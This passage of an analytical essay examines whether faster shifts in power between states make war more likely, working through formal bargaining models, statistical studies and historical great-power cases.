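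Fighting in the first year is worth 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14 to the declining state. Taking the entire prize for ten years and then fighting is worth more, about 15.2, because the state loses little strength in the meantime and puts off the costs of war. The rising state also gains from waiting, since a war now is worth 2 to it and a war in year ten is worth about 2.4 today, even if it receives nothing until then. It can keep the declining state from attacking without giving up the entire prize, by offering 89% in the first year, falling to 80% in the tenth.

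Both governments therefore keep the peace for ten years while expecting a war at the end. An observer could not tell from goodwill during those years whether the peace will last. The war starts just before the decline speeds up, when waiting another year would mean a large loss of power for the declining state.

This delay makes claims about speed harder to test. Fogg measures the speed of a power shift as its average yearly change over the previous five years. By this measure, the shift in the example would be about 1 point a year when war broke out. A researcher would probably classify the war as occurring during a slow shift, although its cause was the faster shift that both governments saw coming.

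### How patience changes the result

The discount factor matters far more in a long shift than in a short one. The table uses Powell's version of the costs, in which each side loses a tenth of the prize every year after a war. The declining state again starts with a 70% chance of winning, and the rising state can hand over the entire prize.

| Discount factor | Threshold over 1 year | Threshold over 10 years | Threshold over 20 years | Slowest steady fall that rules out lasting peace |
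|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 24 points | More than 70 | More than 70 | 9.1 points a year for 7 years |
| 0.95 | 22 points | 47 points | More than 70 | 4.4 points a year for 15 years |
| 0.98 | 21 points | 29 points | 40 points | 1.7 points a year for 38 years |
| 0.99 | 20 points | 24 points | 29 points | 0.9 points a year for 76 years |

"More than 70" means that no fall is large enough, since the declining state has only 70 points to lose.

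A declining state's patience hardly matters if power shifts within a year, but if the shift takes twenty years, patience determines whether war can be unavoidable. An impatient government cares little about being weak in twenty years, so a good share of the prize now can persuade it to keep the peace. A patient government cares almost as much about that future weakness as about today's prize, and the rising state can't credibly promise to treat it well later, so it may choose to fight now.

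The slowest dangerous speed of decline is roughly proportional to the rate at which governments discount the future. A government that discounts by 10% a year can tolerate a decline about ten times as fast as one that discounts by 1%. If governments didn't discount at all, any fall of more than 20 points would rule out lasting peace, whether it took one year or a hundred.

Patience could make even ordinary economic growth dangerous. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined power, the dominant state's chance falls by about 33 percentage points over 24 years in the fast transition. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall of more than about 32 points over that time makes lasting peace impossible. With a discount factor of 0.95, no fall over 24 years would be large enough to do so. The slow challenger needs about 142 years to gain the same 33 points, which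 is far too slow to cause war in this way even with a discount factor of 0.99. So the slower transition is still safer at any given level of patience short of complete.

Real governments may not be this patient. A leader who expects to leave office in five years may not care much about the balance of power in 24 years. But a general staff or a ruling party may plan over decades, and some leaders care about how their country will fare after they are gone. The model's result requires only that the people who decide on war value the distant future, whatever their reasons.

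Governments also need to believe the forecast. Krainin assumes that both governments know the whole path of power in advance, a much stronger assumption over twenty years than over one. Kugler and Tammen expected China to overtake the United States in 30 to 50 years, but warned that political capacity is too volatile to predict accurately. They added that the speed of growth matters less than "the essential trend". In Krainin's model this is close to true for very patient governments. But a government that went to war over such a trend would accept the certain harm of war now to avoid a later loss that even sympathetic forecasters could date only to within a twenty-year range.

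## Why speed may make little difference

A faster power shift can make one government more willing to fight and the other less willing, so speed may have no consistent effect on the risk of war. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), the political scientists Kim and Morrow developed a model in which this happens, and their statistical tests on past power shifts also found that growth rates had little effect. In their model, unlike Powell's and Krainin's, war requires the rising state to challenge and the declining state to resist.

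### A contest with a fixed end

The transition runs from *t* = −1, when the declining state is stronger, to *t* = 1, when the rising state is stronger. The two are equally strong at *t* = 0. They dispute a prize, such as a territory, and the status quo is the share that the rising state holds. If the rising state challenges and the declining state resists, they fight a war that settles how the prize is divided until *t* = 1.

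Mesterton-Gibbons, a mathematician, sets out the mathematics in his lecture notes *War and Power*. A war can end in any division of the prize, from nothing for the rising state to everything. When the two are equal, every division is equally likely. Before that, bad results for the rising state are likelier, and the growth rate *g*, a number between 0 and 1, determines by how much. With *g* = 0.8, a war at the start is nine times as likely to leave the rising state with almost nothing as with almost everything. With *g* = 0.4, it is a little over twice as likely. The rising state's expected share from a war at time *t* is

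1/2 + *g* × *t*/6.

Over the whole transition this share climbs from 37% to 63% when growth is 0.8, and from 43% to 57% when growth is 0.4.

### When the declining state stops resisting

Kim and Morrow assume that a declining state that gives in once will give in to every later challenge, because its prospects only get worse. The rising state then always receives, without fighting, the share it could expect from a war at that time.

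The declining state therefore has to choose between fighting now, which fixes the division at today's odds, and giving in, which lets its share shrink as the odds worsen. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average share, fixing the division is worth *g*(1 − *t*)²/12 to it. It resists for as long as this exceeds its cost of war, *C*, and stops resisting at

*t* = 1 − √(12*C*/*g*).

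Holding the entire prize throughout the transition would be worth 2. Suppose a war costs 2% of that, or 0.04. With growth of 0.4, the declining state yields at about *t* = −0.10, shortly before the two states are equal in power, but with growth of 0.8 it yields at about *t* = 0.23, well after its rival has overtaken it. A state that is losing power quickly expects worse terms later, so it has reason to fight until later in the transition. On its own, this would make fast catch-up more dangerous.

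### Fight now or wait

The rising state knows when its rival will stop resisting. It can fight before then, or it can accept the status quo while it waits and gain concessions afterwards without fighting.

Suppose the rising state holds a quarter of the prize, and is also risk-neutral and loses 0.04 in a war. With growth of 0.4, fighting at the start is worth 2 × 0.433 − 0.04, or about 0.83. Waiting is worth about 0.81, so the rising state fights. The value of waiting consists of 0.23 from the status quo until the rival yields and 0.58 from the concessions afterwards.

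With growth of 0.8, the rising state prefers to wait. A war at the start is now worth only about 0.69, because the rising state begins further behind and would be stuck with poor terms until *t* = 1. Waiting is worth about 0.76, and it remains better than war at every later moment before the declining state yields. The declining state resists for longer in the fast transition, but the rising state no longer wants to fight.

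Slower growth doesn't always make war more likely. If growth is 0.2, the declining state yields at about *t* = −0.55, and the rising state does slightly better by waiting until then than by fighting. If growth is 0.12 or less, the declining state never resists. The pair that fights when growth is 0.4 would stay at peace if growth were half or twice that.

In Kim and Morrow's appendix, across typical values, the rising state becomes more willing to fight as growth falls, except when it holds less than a fifth of the prize or, if it is risk-neutral, more than half. These calculations treat the moment of yielding as independent of growth, although it changes with growth. When the example includes both growth's direct effect and its effect through the moment of yielding, a rising state is most willing to fight at growth of about 0.3, where it fights if it holds less than 28% of the prize. At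 growth of 0.8, it fights only if it holds less than 22%.

### Growth rate or length of the transition

The growth rate *g* in this model is an imperfect measure of how fast power shifts. Because the transition always lasts two units of time, a higher *g* moves the odds further rather than moving them the same distance in less time.

If the transition with growth of 0.4 takes 20 years, one unit of time is 10 years and a cost of 0.04 is two-fifths of a year's prize. If the same shift in the odds took 10 years, that cost would be twice as large relative to what is at stake during the transition. The declining state would then yield at about *t* = −0.55, and a risk-neutral rising state would never fight, even if it held nothing. If the shift took 40 years, the rising state would fight whenever it held less than 36% of the prize, up from 27% in the 20-year case.

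By this measure, the slower transition is more dangerous, for a reason that has little to do with equality. A longer transition gives the winner of a war more time to enjoy its terms, while the cost of fighting stays the same.

### What matters more than speed

Whether the rising state fights depends heavily on how dissatisfied it is. With growth of 0.4, it could expect 43% of the prize from a war at the start, but it fights only if it holds less than 27%. Dissatisfaction plays a similar role in Powell's (1996) bargaining model, where the probability of war depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the division that the two states expect force to produce.

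The cost of war matters even more. If a war costs each side 0.01 instead of 0.04, the rising state fights when it holds less than 42% or 43% of the prize, and this threshold barely changes as growth rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If the cost is above about 0.09, or 4.5% of the prize's total value, two risk-neutral states never fight, regardless of the growth rate or how little the rising state holds.

Kim and Morrow conclude from the role of costs that power transitions cannot cause major wars. They reason that no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They also reason that a government should press a demand whenever it expects to gain from it, and that if its rise is foreseeable, its rivals should grant each demand as its power increases, so grievances do not build up. The same reasoning applies whether a shift takes the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's capabilities,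 so parity has no special significance.

Kim and Morrow explain major wars as small ones that spread. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Other great powers join if one issue matters to all of them or if their separate disputes are linked. Kim and Morrow follow the historian Geoffrey Blainey on why such wars last. The two sides are more evenly matched, they fight on several fronts, allies disagree about peace terms, and no outside power is left that could end the war by threatening to intervene.

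This account assumes that governments can foresee a shift in power many years ahead but fail to foresee that their rivals' allies will join a war. Some did make that mistake, but alliances are often easier to observe than future growth. The argument about grievances also assumes that governments will adjust terms continually, whereas in the model the status quo stays fixed until the declining state yields. Doran's view that established states are slow to make room for newcomers suggests that the model is more realistic than the argument on this point.

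### Two ways to describe a taste for risk

Kim and Morrow attribute their results to the two governments' different evaluations of the changing risks of war. A risk-acceptant government would rather take an even chance of gaining or losing some ground than keep what it has, while a risk-averse one would rather keep what it has. Their results suggest that war is more likely when the rising state is risk-acceptant and the declining state is risk-averse.

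Mesterton-Gibbons found that the second half of this result depends on the choice of utility function, the formula that turns a state's share of the prize into a value and reflects its attitude to risk. If *y* is the declining state's share and *r* measures its acceptance of risk, its utility could be *y*^*r* or 1 − (1 − *y*)^(1/*r*). In both formulas, a state is risk-averse if *r* is below 1 and risk-acceptant if *r* is above 1. Kim and Morrow use the second formula for the declining state and the first for the rising state.

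With growth of 0.8 and a war cost of 0.04, a risk-neutral declining state yields at *t* = 0.23 under either formula. Under Kim and Morrow's formula, a risk-averse state with *r* = 0.5 also yields at 0.23, while a risk-acceptant one with *r* = 2 yields earlier, at 0.13. Under the other formula, the risk-averse state yields earlier than the risk-acceptant one.

Mesterton-Gibbons prefers to use one formula for both states because the same psychology presumably governs both. But he admits that using the second formula for both would be just as consistent and would restore Kim and Morrow's result for the declining state.

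That option also weakens their result for the rising state. If the rising state is risk-neutral, holds a quarter of the prize and growth is 0.4, it gains 0.020 by fighting at the start. If *r* = 2 instead, it gains 0.039 under the first formula but only 0.007 under the second. The model's predictions about risk are therefore much less secure than its predictions about dissatisfaction and the cost of war.

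### If the declining state can attack

In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) objects that power transition theory doesn't make clear why a rising state would start a war when it has much to gain by waiting. He thinks a theory of power shifts should be built around the declining state's decision. Kim and Morrow partly answer this objection. In their model, a rising state fights only when the status quo is poor and its rival won't yield for some time, but the declining state can only respond to a challenge.

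Letting it attack changes the conclusion about speed. The table assumes two risk-neutral states and a war cost of 0.04 each.

| Growth rate | Rising state challenges if it holds less than | Declining state attacks at the start if its rival holds more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 26% |

As growth rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the range of shares that satisfies both states shrinks from 18 points to 4. Settling the rising state's grievances does not prevent war either. With growth of 0.4, a rising state that already held the 43% it could expect from a war would have no reason to challenge its rival, but the rival would attack to stop the rising state's share from growing further.

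Governments that could adjust the terms freely would choose a share within the range and keep the peace. But under these assumptions the range exists only if the growth rate is less than 27 times the cost of war, which is always true when the cost is 0.04. When the cost is 0.01, no fixed share satisfies both states once growth exceeds 0.27. Speed is then dangerous for much the same reason as in Powell's argument. The finding that speed matters little therefore depends heavily on the assumption that only the rising state can start a war.

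Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, nevertheless groups Kim and Morrow with theorists who think rapid shifts cause war by frightening the declining state. That doesn't match Kim and Morrow's own account, in which changes in the expected outcome of war provide no such motive, though it does describe why their declining state resists.

### What the declining state concedes

Kim and Morrow also assume generous concessions to the rising state. In Powell's territorial example, a state with a 60% chance of winning would accept 48% of the territory, while Kim and Morrow's rising state would get the full 60%. If the rising state got less, its rival would give in sooner, but the rising state would also gain less by waiting, so the effect on the risk of war is again ambiguous.

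Concessions in the model also adjust to any shift in power. Powell's *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996) considers a declining state that doesn't know how much its rival wants, as Britain didn't in the 1930s. The state would rather appease a rival with limited aims and fight one with unlimited aims, and if war is coming, it prefers to fight early. Kim and Morrow's declining state does not face this uncertainty.

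The fixed end of the transition may matter more than either assumption. Nothing after *t* = 1 counts, so a declining state always yields eventually, because it has too little time left to benefit from a war. A short future can make a large difference. In Chadefaux's two-period version of the commitment problem, peace is impossible only if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles between the periods, for instance from 30% to about 62%. In Powell's model, where the future never ends, a rise from 30% to 52% was enough. If Kim and Morrow's states cared about the years after the transition, the declining state would resist for longer and the rising state would gain more by waiting, so both of the opposing effects of speed would be stronger.

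Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, give a different reason to doubt that speed is decisive. They add repeated, costly arming to one of Powell's models and, like Krainin, find that a long, slow shift can lead to preventive war. The rising state could spend its arming money on something else, and a war now would spare it that expense, so the declining state has to compensate it every year to keep the peace. Suppose arming costs the rising state 0.3 of a year's prize annually and, as in the earlier example, a war would cost the two states 4 in total. With a discount factor of 0.95, after 24 years the compensation adds up to more than the war would cost. The sum depends on how many years the arming lasts, not on how far power shifts each year.

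## What statistical studies of speed have found

Researchers have tested parity many times but speed rarely. Fogg called the literature on speed "scant" in 2009, and it has grown slowly since. Most tests find more conflict when power shifts faster, but the effect is often tiny, and Kim and Morrow found no effect among the great powers.

### Great powers

Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, came close to testing speed but did not measure it directly. They split the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly 20 years and listed every pair of great powers in each, for a total of 119 cases. Using power shares calculated by Doran and Parsons, they sorted the pairs into those whose shares differed by more than 20%, those whose shares stayed closer than that without either state passing the other, and those in which one state overtook the other.

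War broke out in 17 of the 75 unequal pairs (23%), 4 of the 18 pairs that stayed level (22%) and 12 of the 26 pairs in which one state overtook the other (46%). Lasting equality was therefore no more dangerous than inequality, but pairs with an overtaking fought about twice as often. This roughly fits the view that faster power shifts make war more likely.

This evidence is thin, because a gap as large as the one between 22% and 46% would turn up by chance about one time in eight even if overtaking made no difference among near-equal states. The real uncertainty is greater, because the cases aren't independent. The First World War alone makes six pairs, since it set Germany and Austria-Hungary against Britain, France and Russia. Houweling and Siccama also counted a state as overtaking an existing great power if it joined the group with a higher score, so the United States in 1900 and China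 in 1950 count as overtakers whether or not they were growing quickly. A pair that drifted from just below equality to just above it counts the same as a pair whose capability ratio doubled.

They admit that the design is primitive and that the 20-year periods rest on a guess about how long governments take to respond. A war early in a period counts as following an overtaking even if the overtaking came later in the same period.

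They also tested Doran's critical points on the three or four strongest states. Of the 20 pairs with a critical point, 11 fought, and none of the other 16 did. This looks like a much stronger result, but it gives little support to the claim about speed, because Doran's critical points include both the moment when a state's rise starts to slow, when its share of power is changing fastest, and its peak, when its share isn't changing.

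Kim and Morrow tested growth rates directly and found no effect on whether power shifts among great powers led to war. That agrees with their model, in which a faster shift makes one government more willing to fight and the other less willing. But there are few great-power cases to test. If 119 cases like Houweling and Siccama's were split into a fast half and a slow half, and the true risk of war were 33% in the fast half and 22% in the slow half, a standard test would detect the difference only about one time in four. Kim and Morrow's null result is therefore good evidence against a huge effect of speed but weak evidence against a moderate one.

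Their tests also showed that measures of a state's capabilities have to include the support it can expect from its allies. Declining states look for allies, so the real transition may come some time after the rising state's own resources have surpassed its rival's. This complicates any measure of speed that uses growth rates alone, because gaining or losing an ally can shift the balance between two states in a day.

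In his doctoral dissertation, *Dyadic power theory*, Schampel (1990) measured speed more directly than any of these. Using Kugler's data on national power, he calculated the velocity of change in the capability ratio before a war or a new alliance, and its acceleration, meaning how quickly the velocity was changing. His reasoning, which was close to Organski's, was that leaders who see a rapid change have little time to react, so they turn to war or to allies instead of summits and conferences. He found moderate correlations with velocity and little correlation with acceleration. The result for acceleration is only weak evidence against Doran's view that changes in the trend cause the shock, because acceleration is zero when a rise starts to slow, which is one of the moments Doran thinks most dangerous.

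In a 1993 article on neighbouring states, Schampel described slow change as close to a sufficient condition for peace. This claim is weaker than it sounds because war between any two given states is so rare that peace follows almost any condition, including fast change, in almost every year. We need to know how much more often war follows a fast shift than a slow one.

*Rising Powers, Subordinate Monopolization, and Major Interstate War* (Gill-Tiney 2023), a doctoral thesis, examines 13 rising powers between 1816 and 2010. All 13 accumulated resources rapidly, which is how the thesis defines a rising power, but only some fought other great powers. The thesis finds that the difference depends most consistently on how they treated weaker states. Conflict was more likely when a rising power tried to shut its rivals out of weaker states, as Japan did with Russia in Korea before 1904, and less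 likely when it left access open. Relative power explained the pattern less consistently. Because the thesis includes no slow risers, it can't show whether speed raised the danger for all 13, but speed can't be the main reason some fought and others didn't.

### Half a million pairs of states

The largest test of speed is Fogg's thesis for his bachelor's and master's degrees at MIT. His data have about 572,000 rows, one for each pair of states in each year from 1821 to 2001. He measures speed as the average yearly change, over the previous five years, in the difference between the two states' CINC scores. His main tests ignore the direction of the change and rescale it so that 0 is no change and 1 is the fastest change in the data.

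He counts any use of force between two states as a war, so a border skirmish has the same weight as the German invasion of Poland. By this definition he finds 616 wars, about one for every 930 pair-years (0.11%).

His most careful regression compares each pair of states with itself over time. It controls for the gap in power, the pair's average power, alliances, regime type, diplomatic missions, the year, and what he calls relevance, which combines the distance between the two states with the power of the larger one. Moving from no shift to the fastest shift in the data raises the chance of war in a given year by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3.

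Hardly any pair comes near the fastest shift, however. The average is 0.009 on his scale, with a standard deviation of 0.032. An increase of one standard deviation raises the yearly chance of war by about 0.2 percentage points, which nearly triples the average chance of 0.11% but still leaves it at about 0.3%.

The relative effect may be smaller than that, because Fogg's numbers are not quite consistent. A linear regression always reproduces the average outcome when every variable is at its average, and five of his simplest regressions all imply an average chance of war of about 0.3% a year, not 0.11%. If the average is really 0.3%, an increase of one standard deviation raises the risk by about two-thirds instead of nearly tripling it. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that the data still include some years of war after the first, which he intended to drop. Those years would also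 include changes in power caused by the fighting itself.

When Fogg instead divides the difference in CINC scores by the pair's average power, a larger shift no longer has a clear effect in a simple regression, and it has a slightly negative one with full controls (a fall of 0.35 points over the whole range, with a standard error of 0.2). He concludes that absolute changes in power predict war better than proportional ones.

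Another explanation is that his absolute measure partly picks out great powers. Suppose one pair of states has CINC scores of 0.20 and 0.10, and another has scores of 0.002 and 0.001. If the weaker state in each pair gains 5.9% on the stronger in a year, as in the fast transition, the gap shrinks by about 0.006 in the first pair and 0.00006 in the second. Fogg's absolute measure therefore records a shift a hundred times as fast for the great powers, although both weaker states are catching up at the same rate. Great powers also fight more often for many other reasons. His controls for average power and his comparison of each pair with itself reduce this problem, but a large state's relations with everyone else will still look unusually volatile. If its share of world power falls by a point, nearly all its pairs record a shift of about a point in the same year. These observations aren't independent,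 so a standard error of 0.3 points probably understates the uncertainty.

The proportional measure also keeps the direction of the change, so widening and narrowing gaps cancel out, while the absolute measure treats them alike. Fogg defines a proportional measure without direction, which would be the closest to the difference in growth rates, but he doesn't use it in his main regressions. We therefore can't tell whether the effect vanished because he made the measure proportional or because he included direction.

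A challenger that falls further behind can count as a fast shift on the absolute measure, but nobody has argued that this is a power transition. When Fogg keeps the direction of the shift in a simple regression, widening gaps go with more war than narrowing ones, the opposite of what power transition theorists would predict. That regression has no controls, so it is weak evidence. With controls and interactions between the variables, the results fit Organski's theory better, because fast shifts are more dangerous for pairs of states that are relevant to each other and for pairs that are nearly equal in power.

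Military spending and personnel make up a third of the CINC, so a fast shift in Fogg's data is sometimes a fast military build-up. He notes that Lemke treated a rapid build-up by the weaker state as a sign that it is committed to changing the status quo. On that reading, speed predicts war because it is a sign of dissatisfaction, and giving governments more time to adjust would not help much.

### Shifts that governments could expect

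Fogg and Schampel studied past changes in power, but the commitment problem is about future changes, which a few studies have tried to measure.

*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook on the causes of war, uses a measure from a 2020 study by Shirkey. It is the proportion by which two states' capability ratio will change between this year and the next, regardless of which state gains. If the states' CINC scores are A and B this year and A′ and B′ next year, the measure equals 1 minus (A × B′)/(A′ × B), with the fraction inverted if it is above 1. The result ranges from 0 (no change) to 1. Unlike Fogg's absolute measure, this one treats large and small states alike.

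The chapter applies it to pairs of states that could plausibly fight, meaning neighbours and pairs that include a great power, from 1816 to 2010. The outcome is the start of any militarised dispute, which includes incidents short of war. A larger shift next year is associated with a higher chance of a dispute this year. The association is statistically significant but, by the chapter's own account, negligible in practice. The model controls only for how long the pair had been at peace.

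The average shift in these data is 0.08 and the median is 0.05. The fast transition, with growth of 8% against 2%, scores 0.056, so nearly half of all pair-years contain a shift as fast as that one. Nearly half of all neighbours can't be in the middle of a fast power transition, so most of these yearly changes must be temporary, and some must be errors in the data. The fast transition is fast because the same change happens twelve years in a row, and a one-year measure can't separate this from a single year of unusually high steel output. Noise of this kind usually pulls an estimated effect towards zero.

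The chapter also uses the actual shift in power as a stand-in for the shift leaders expected. Bell and Johnson's 2015 article, *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to improve on this. It used a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, then calculated the state's expected future chance of winning a war. It found that when a state's expected chance rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

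Bell and Johnson's finding is the best statistical support for the preventive war argument because it uses a forecast instead of hindsight and identifies who should attack whom. If fast change simply made everybody nervous, we would expect both sides to start more wars, but Bell and Johnson find that the extra attacks are aimed at the state whose prospects are improving. Their forecast is still a statistician's, and leaders may have predicted something else. If Doran is right that leaders extend the recent trend in a straight line, a good forecasting model will differ most from the leaders' own forecasts at the moments he thinks most dangerous.

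Fogg's data provide less direct evidence on the same question. Among wars between the states most relevant to each other and closest to parity, the dissatisfied state started only about half, according to the Correlates of War Project's coding (49% of 146 wars on a broad definition and 53% of 51 on a narrow one). Many of the others could have been preventive attacks, but a state that is content with the status quo isn't always in decline, and in some of these wars the project coded neither side as dissatisfied.

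In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) set the expected shift in power themselves in a laboratory experiment. Students in Nanjing played a bargaining game with two stages and 10 tokens to divide in each. A rising player offers a split, and a declining player accepts it or fights. A fight costs each of them 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20. In one version, the declining player's chance of winning falls from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second. Fighting at once is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, more than the 10 the rising player can offer in the first stage. In the other version, the chance falls from 70% to 30%. Fighting at once is then worth 9 tokens on average, so the rising player can offer more than that.

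The declining players fought in the first stage 56.6% of the time after the larger shift and 41.0% of the time after the smaller one (p = 0.004). When the rising player had offered all 10 tokens, the figures were 46.8% and 25.1%. Theory predicts a fight every time after the larger shift and never after the smaller one, so the players responded to the incentive, but far less sharply than predicted.

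It is less clear what the players were responding to. The declining player's second-stage odds of winning were the same in both versions, so the researchers made the shift larger by raising that player's first-stage odds. In this game, whether war is unavoidable depends only on the cost of fighting and the declining player's first-stage odds, as long as those odds later fall below one half. Some players may have fought more often only because they were more likely to win. Starting the odds at 80% in both versions, then lowering them to 60% in one and 30% in the other, would isolate the effect of the shift.

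Abbink and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Tingley in which players bargained repeatedly with no fixed end. Players fought more preventive wars when the future counted for more. This agrees with models in which patience makes a declining state readier to attack. The result is also easier to interpret, because changing how much the future counts doesn't alter anyone's chance of winning.

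### Why the results differ

| Study | Cases | Speed or expected change | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schampel | Pairs of states before wars and new alliances | Velocity and acceleration of the capability ratio | War or alliance | Moderate correlation with velocity, little with acceleration |
| Houweling and Siccama | 119 great-power cases, 1816–1975 | Overtaking within about 20 years (an indirect measure) | War | 46% with overtaking, 22% for pairs that stayed level |
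| Kim and Morrow | Great powers | Growth rates | War | No effect |
| Fogg (student thesis) | About 572,000 pair-years, 1821–2001 | Change in the CINC difference over the past five years | Any use of force | One standard deviation adds about 0.2 points a year; no increase with the proportional measure |
| *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* | Pairs of states | Forecast chance of winning a future war | Being attacked | Better prospects raise the risk |
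| *Commitment Problems* | Neighbours and great-power pairs, 1816–2010 | Change in the capability ratio over the next year | Any militarised dispute | Significant but negligible in size |
| Abbink and colleagues | 160 students in two versions of a game | Fall in the chance of winning from 80% or 70% to 30% | Fighting in the first stage | 56.6% against 41.0% |

Differences in measurement explain much of the variation in findings. Fogg's two results, one positive and one not, come from the same wars and power scores, so readers would have drawn a different conclusion about speed if he had published only one.

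The choice of cases also affects whether a study finds a significant effect. Studying only great powers fits Organski's theory closely but leaves so few wars that a moderate effect can easily go unnoticed. When the data include every pair of states, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, but most of the pairs have nothing to fight over. The same true effect could therefore produce a significant result in Fogg's data and a null result in Kim and Morrow's.

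Studies also differ in the outcomes they measure. A fast shift might produce more threats and incidents without more wars, if governments test each other and then settle. It might also produce more wars without more small disputes, because in the bargaining models a declining state that faces a large enough drop in power attacks at once. Studies that count any militarised dispute measure tension, which is only one of the things people mean when they call fast shifts dangerous.

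I think the estimates are small mainly because of the shape of the effect: the bargaining models predict that speed has no effect until the shift in power passes a threshold. In the one-year example, war became unavoidable only when the declining state's chance of winning fell from 70% to about 48% in a single year. That fall requires a shift of 0.60 on the measure in *Commitment Problems* if each state's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's combined power, or 0.27 if the odds are proportional to the cube of the capability ratio. The average shift in the data is 0.08. Nearly all the observations are far below the threshold, so a regression that fits one smooth curve through all of them will find a small average effect even if the theory is correct.

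In Fogg's graphs without controls, the chance of war is low and almost flat over most of the range of speeds, and it rises steeply only in the fastest fifth of cases. That fits a threshold above which speed raises the risk of war, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the fastest fifth, on his absolute measure, contains most of the great powers.

Long shifts are harder to measure. Krainin's result concerns the total fall in power over many years, which neither Fogg's five-year average nor the one-year measure captures. Only a forecast over a decade or more could test that version of the argument.

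### Risk in a year and risk over a transition

The same relative increase in risk matters much more for two great powers than for two distant small states, because the great powers' starting risk is higher. In Fogg's data, the average pair has about a 0.11% chance of a use of force in any year. If a fast shift triples that chance, the chance over 20 years rises from about 2% to about 6%. In Houweling and Siccama's data, 23% of unequal great-power pairs fought within about 20 years, or roughly 1.3% a year, compared with 46% of pairs with an overtaking, or roughly 3% a year.

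All these studies measure the risk of war in a given year or in a fixed period. Fogg concludes that the danger of speed outweighs the benefit of spending less time at parity, but his regressions can't show this. His conclusion holds only if the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the speed.

In a linear regression like Fogg's, the yearly risk of war rises less than in proportion to speed for any pair of states that has some risk of war without a shift. Suppose the yearly risk is *b* + *k* × *s*, where *s* is the speed, *b* is the risk when power isn't shifting, and *k* is the extra risk per unit of speed. A transition of a given size takes a time proportional to 1/*s*, so the total risk over the transition is proportional to *b*/*s* + *k*, as long as each yearly risk is small. A faster transition therefore has a lower total risk, because *b*/*s* shrinks while *k* stays the same.

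In Fogg's simplest regression with controls, two equal states halfway up his relevance scale have about a 1.8% chance of a use of force each year with no shift, 2.1% with a shift of one standard deviation, and 3.5% with a shift six times as fast. If the slower-shifting pair spends 42 years at parity and the faster pair 7, the total risk over those years is about 59% for the slower pair and 22% for the faster. Taken at face value, his estimates therefore support Alsharabati's conclusion that slow transitions are more dangerous, which Fogg set out to overturn.

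These totals are rough. They include minor clashes, and they assume that the odds are the same every year and that risk rises in a straight line with speed, though it may jump at a threshold. If the steep rise in Fogg's fastest fifth of cases is real, the yearly risk there could grow more than in proportion to speed, and the fastest transitions would be the most dangerous overall. Settling this would require following each pair from the start of its transition to the end and counting how many fought at any point.

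## Whether the historical record can test the claim

Whole transitions are easier to follow in a short list of great-power cases than in half a million pairs of states. Kugler and Organski, who drew up the best-known list, found no major war in the 10 cases without an overtaking and 5 wars in the 10 cases with one. Their count supports the claim that overtaking is dangerous, but it does not separate fast overtakings from slow ones.

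### How little twenty cases can show

If overtaking made no difference, all 5 cases of war would fall among the overtakings only about one time in 60. That calculation treats the 20 cases as independent, though here too a single world war can account for several of them. If the 5 cases came from 3 separate wars, all 3 would fall among the overtakings by chance about one time in ten.

The size of the effect is also very uncertain. Ten cases without a war are compatible with any true risk up to about 31%, and five wars in ten cases are compatible with any true risk from about 19% to 81%. Overtaking could therefore multiply the risk of war many times or raise it only modestly.

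A test of speed could use only the 10 overtakings. Suppose we split them into a fast five and a slow five, and the true risk of war was 80% in the fast group and 20% in the slow one, an enormous effect. A standard exact test would detect the difference less than 40% of the time. Even if 4 of the fast cases and only 1 of the slow ones had ended in war, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

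### Counting pairs or counting wars

Lee chose his cases differently and got nearly the opposite result. He objects to fixed test periods because they include years when power wasn't shifting and split one long shift into several. He looked for pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which the weaker state's GDP changed by at least 20% relative to the stronger state's over about a decade, and in which the declining state's planners saw the other as their main enemy in a region. This gave him 12 cases. War followed in 4 of the 6 cases where the states reached parity or one overtook the other, and in all 6 cases where neither happened.

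Most of the disagreement disappears if we count wars instead of pairs. Eight of the 10 pairs that fought did so in one of the world wars. Both world wars included a pair at parity (Britain and Germany each time, and Germany and Russia in 1914), and so did the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Only the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 did not. Three of the four wars therefore fit power transition theory, although a world war fits it rather easily, because eight great powers make 28 pairs and at least one pair will be near parity almost all the time.

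The lengths of the 12 shifts are at best a rough test of whether speed matters. All five shifts that lasted 16 years or less ended in war, compared with five of the seven longer ones. But Lee stops counting when war breaks out, so shifts that led to war tend to look short whatever their speed. His selection rule also excludes slow shifts.

His table is more informative about who started the wars. The declining state started the fighting in 6 of the 10 pairs, as the preventive war argument predicts, and the rising state in 4. He thinks the declining state's military strategy explains most of the difference. A manoeuvre strategy aims to paralyse an enemy quickly by getting around or through its defences, while an attrition strategy aims to wear down its army in frontal battles. All five declining states with a manoeuvre strategy attacked, but only one of the seven with an attrition strategy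 did (Austria, in 1914).

Lee's explanation matters for the speed of power shifts because a rising state that gains extra troops can use them to fill the gaps in its defence that a manoeuvre strategy would exploit. The declining state may then suddenly lose its chance of a quick victory, even if the two economies are converging slowly. With only 12 cases, though, it is hard to rule out that governments that wanted a war planned for a quick one. Lee replies that states always want a better strategy and often can't find one.

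### Before or after the overtaking

Scholars also disagree about when in a transition war breaks out. Organski first expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up. He and Kugler later measured power by gross national product and found that the great wars came after the overtaking. The political scientist William Thompson measured naval capabilities instead and found that the wars came before it.

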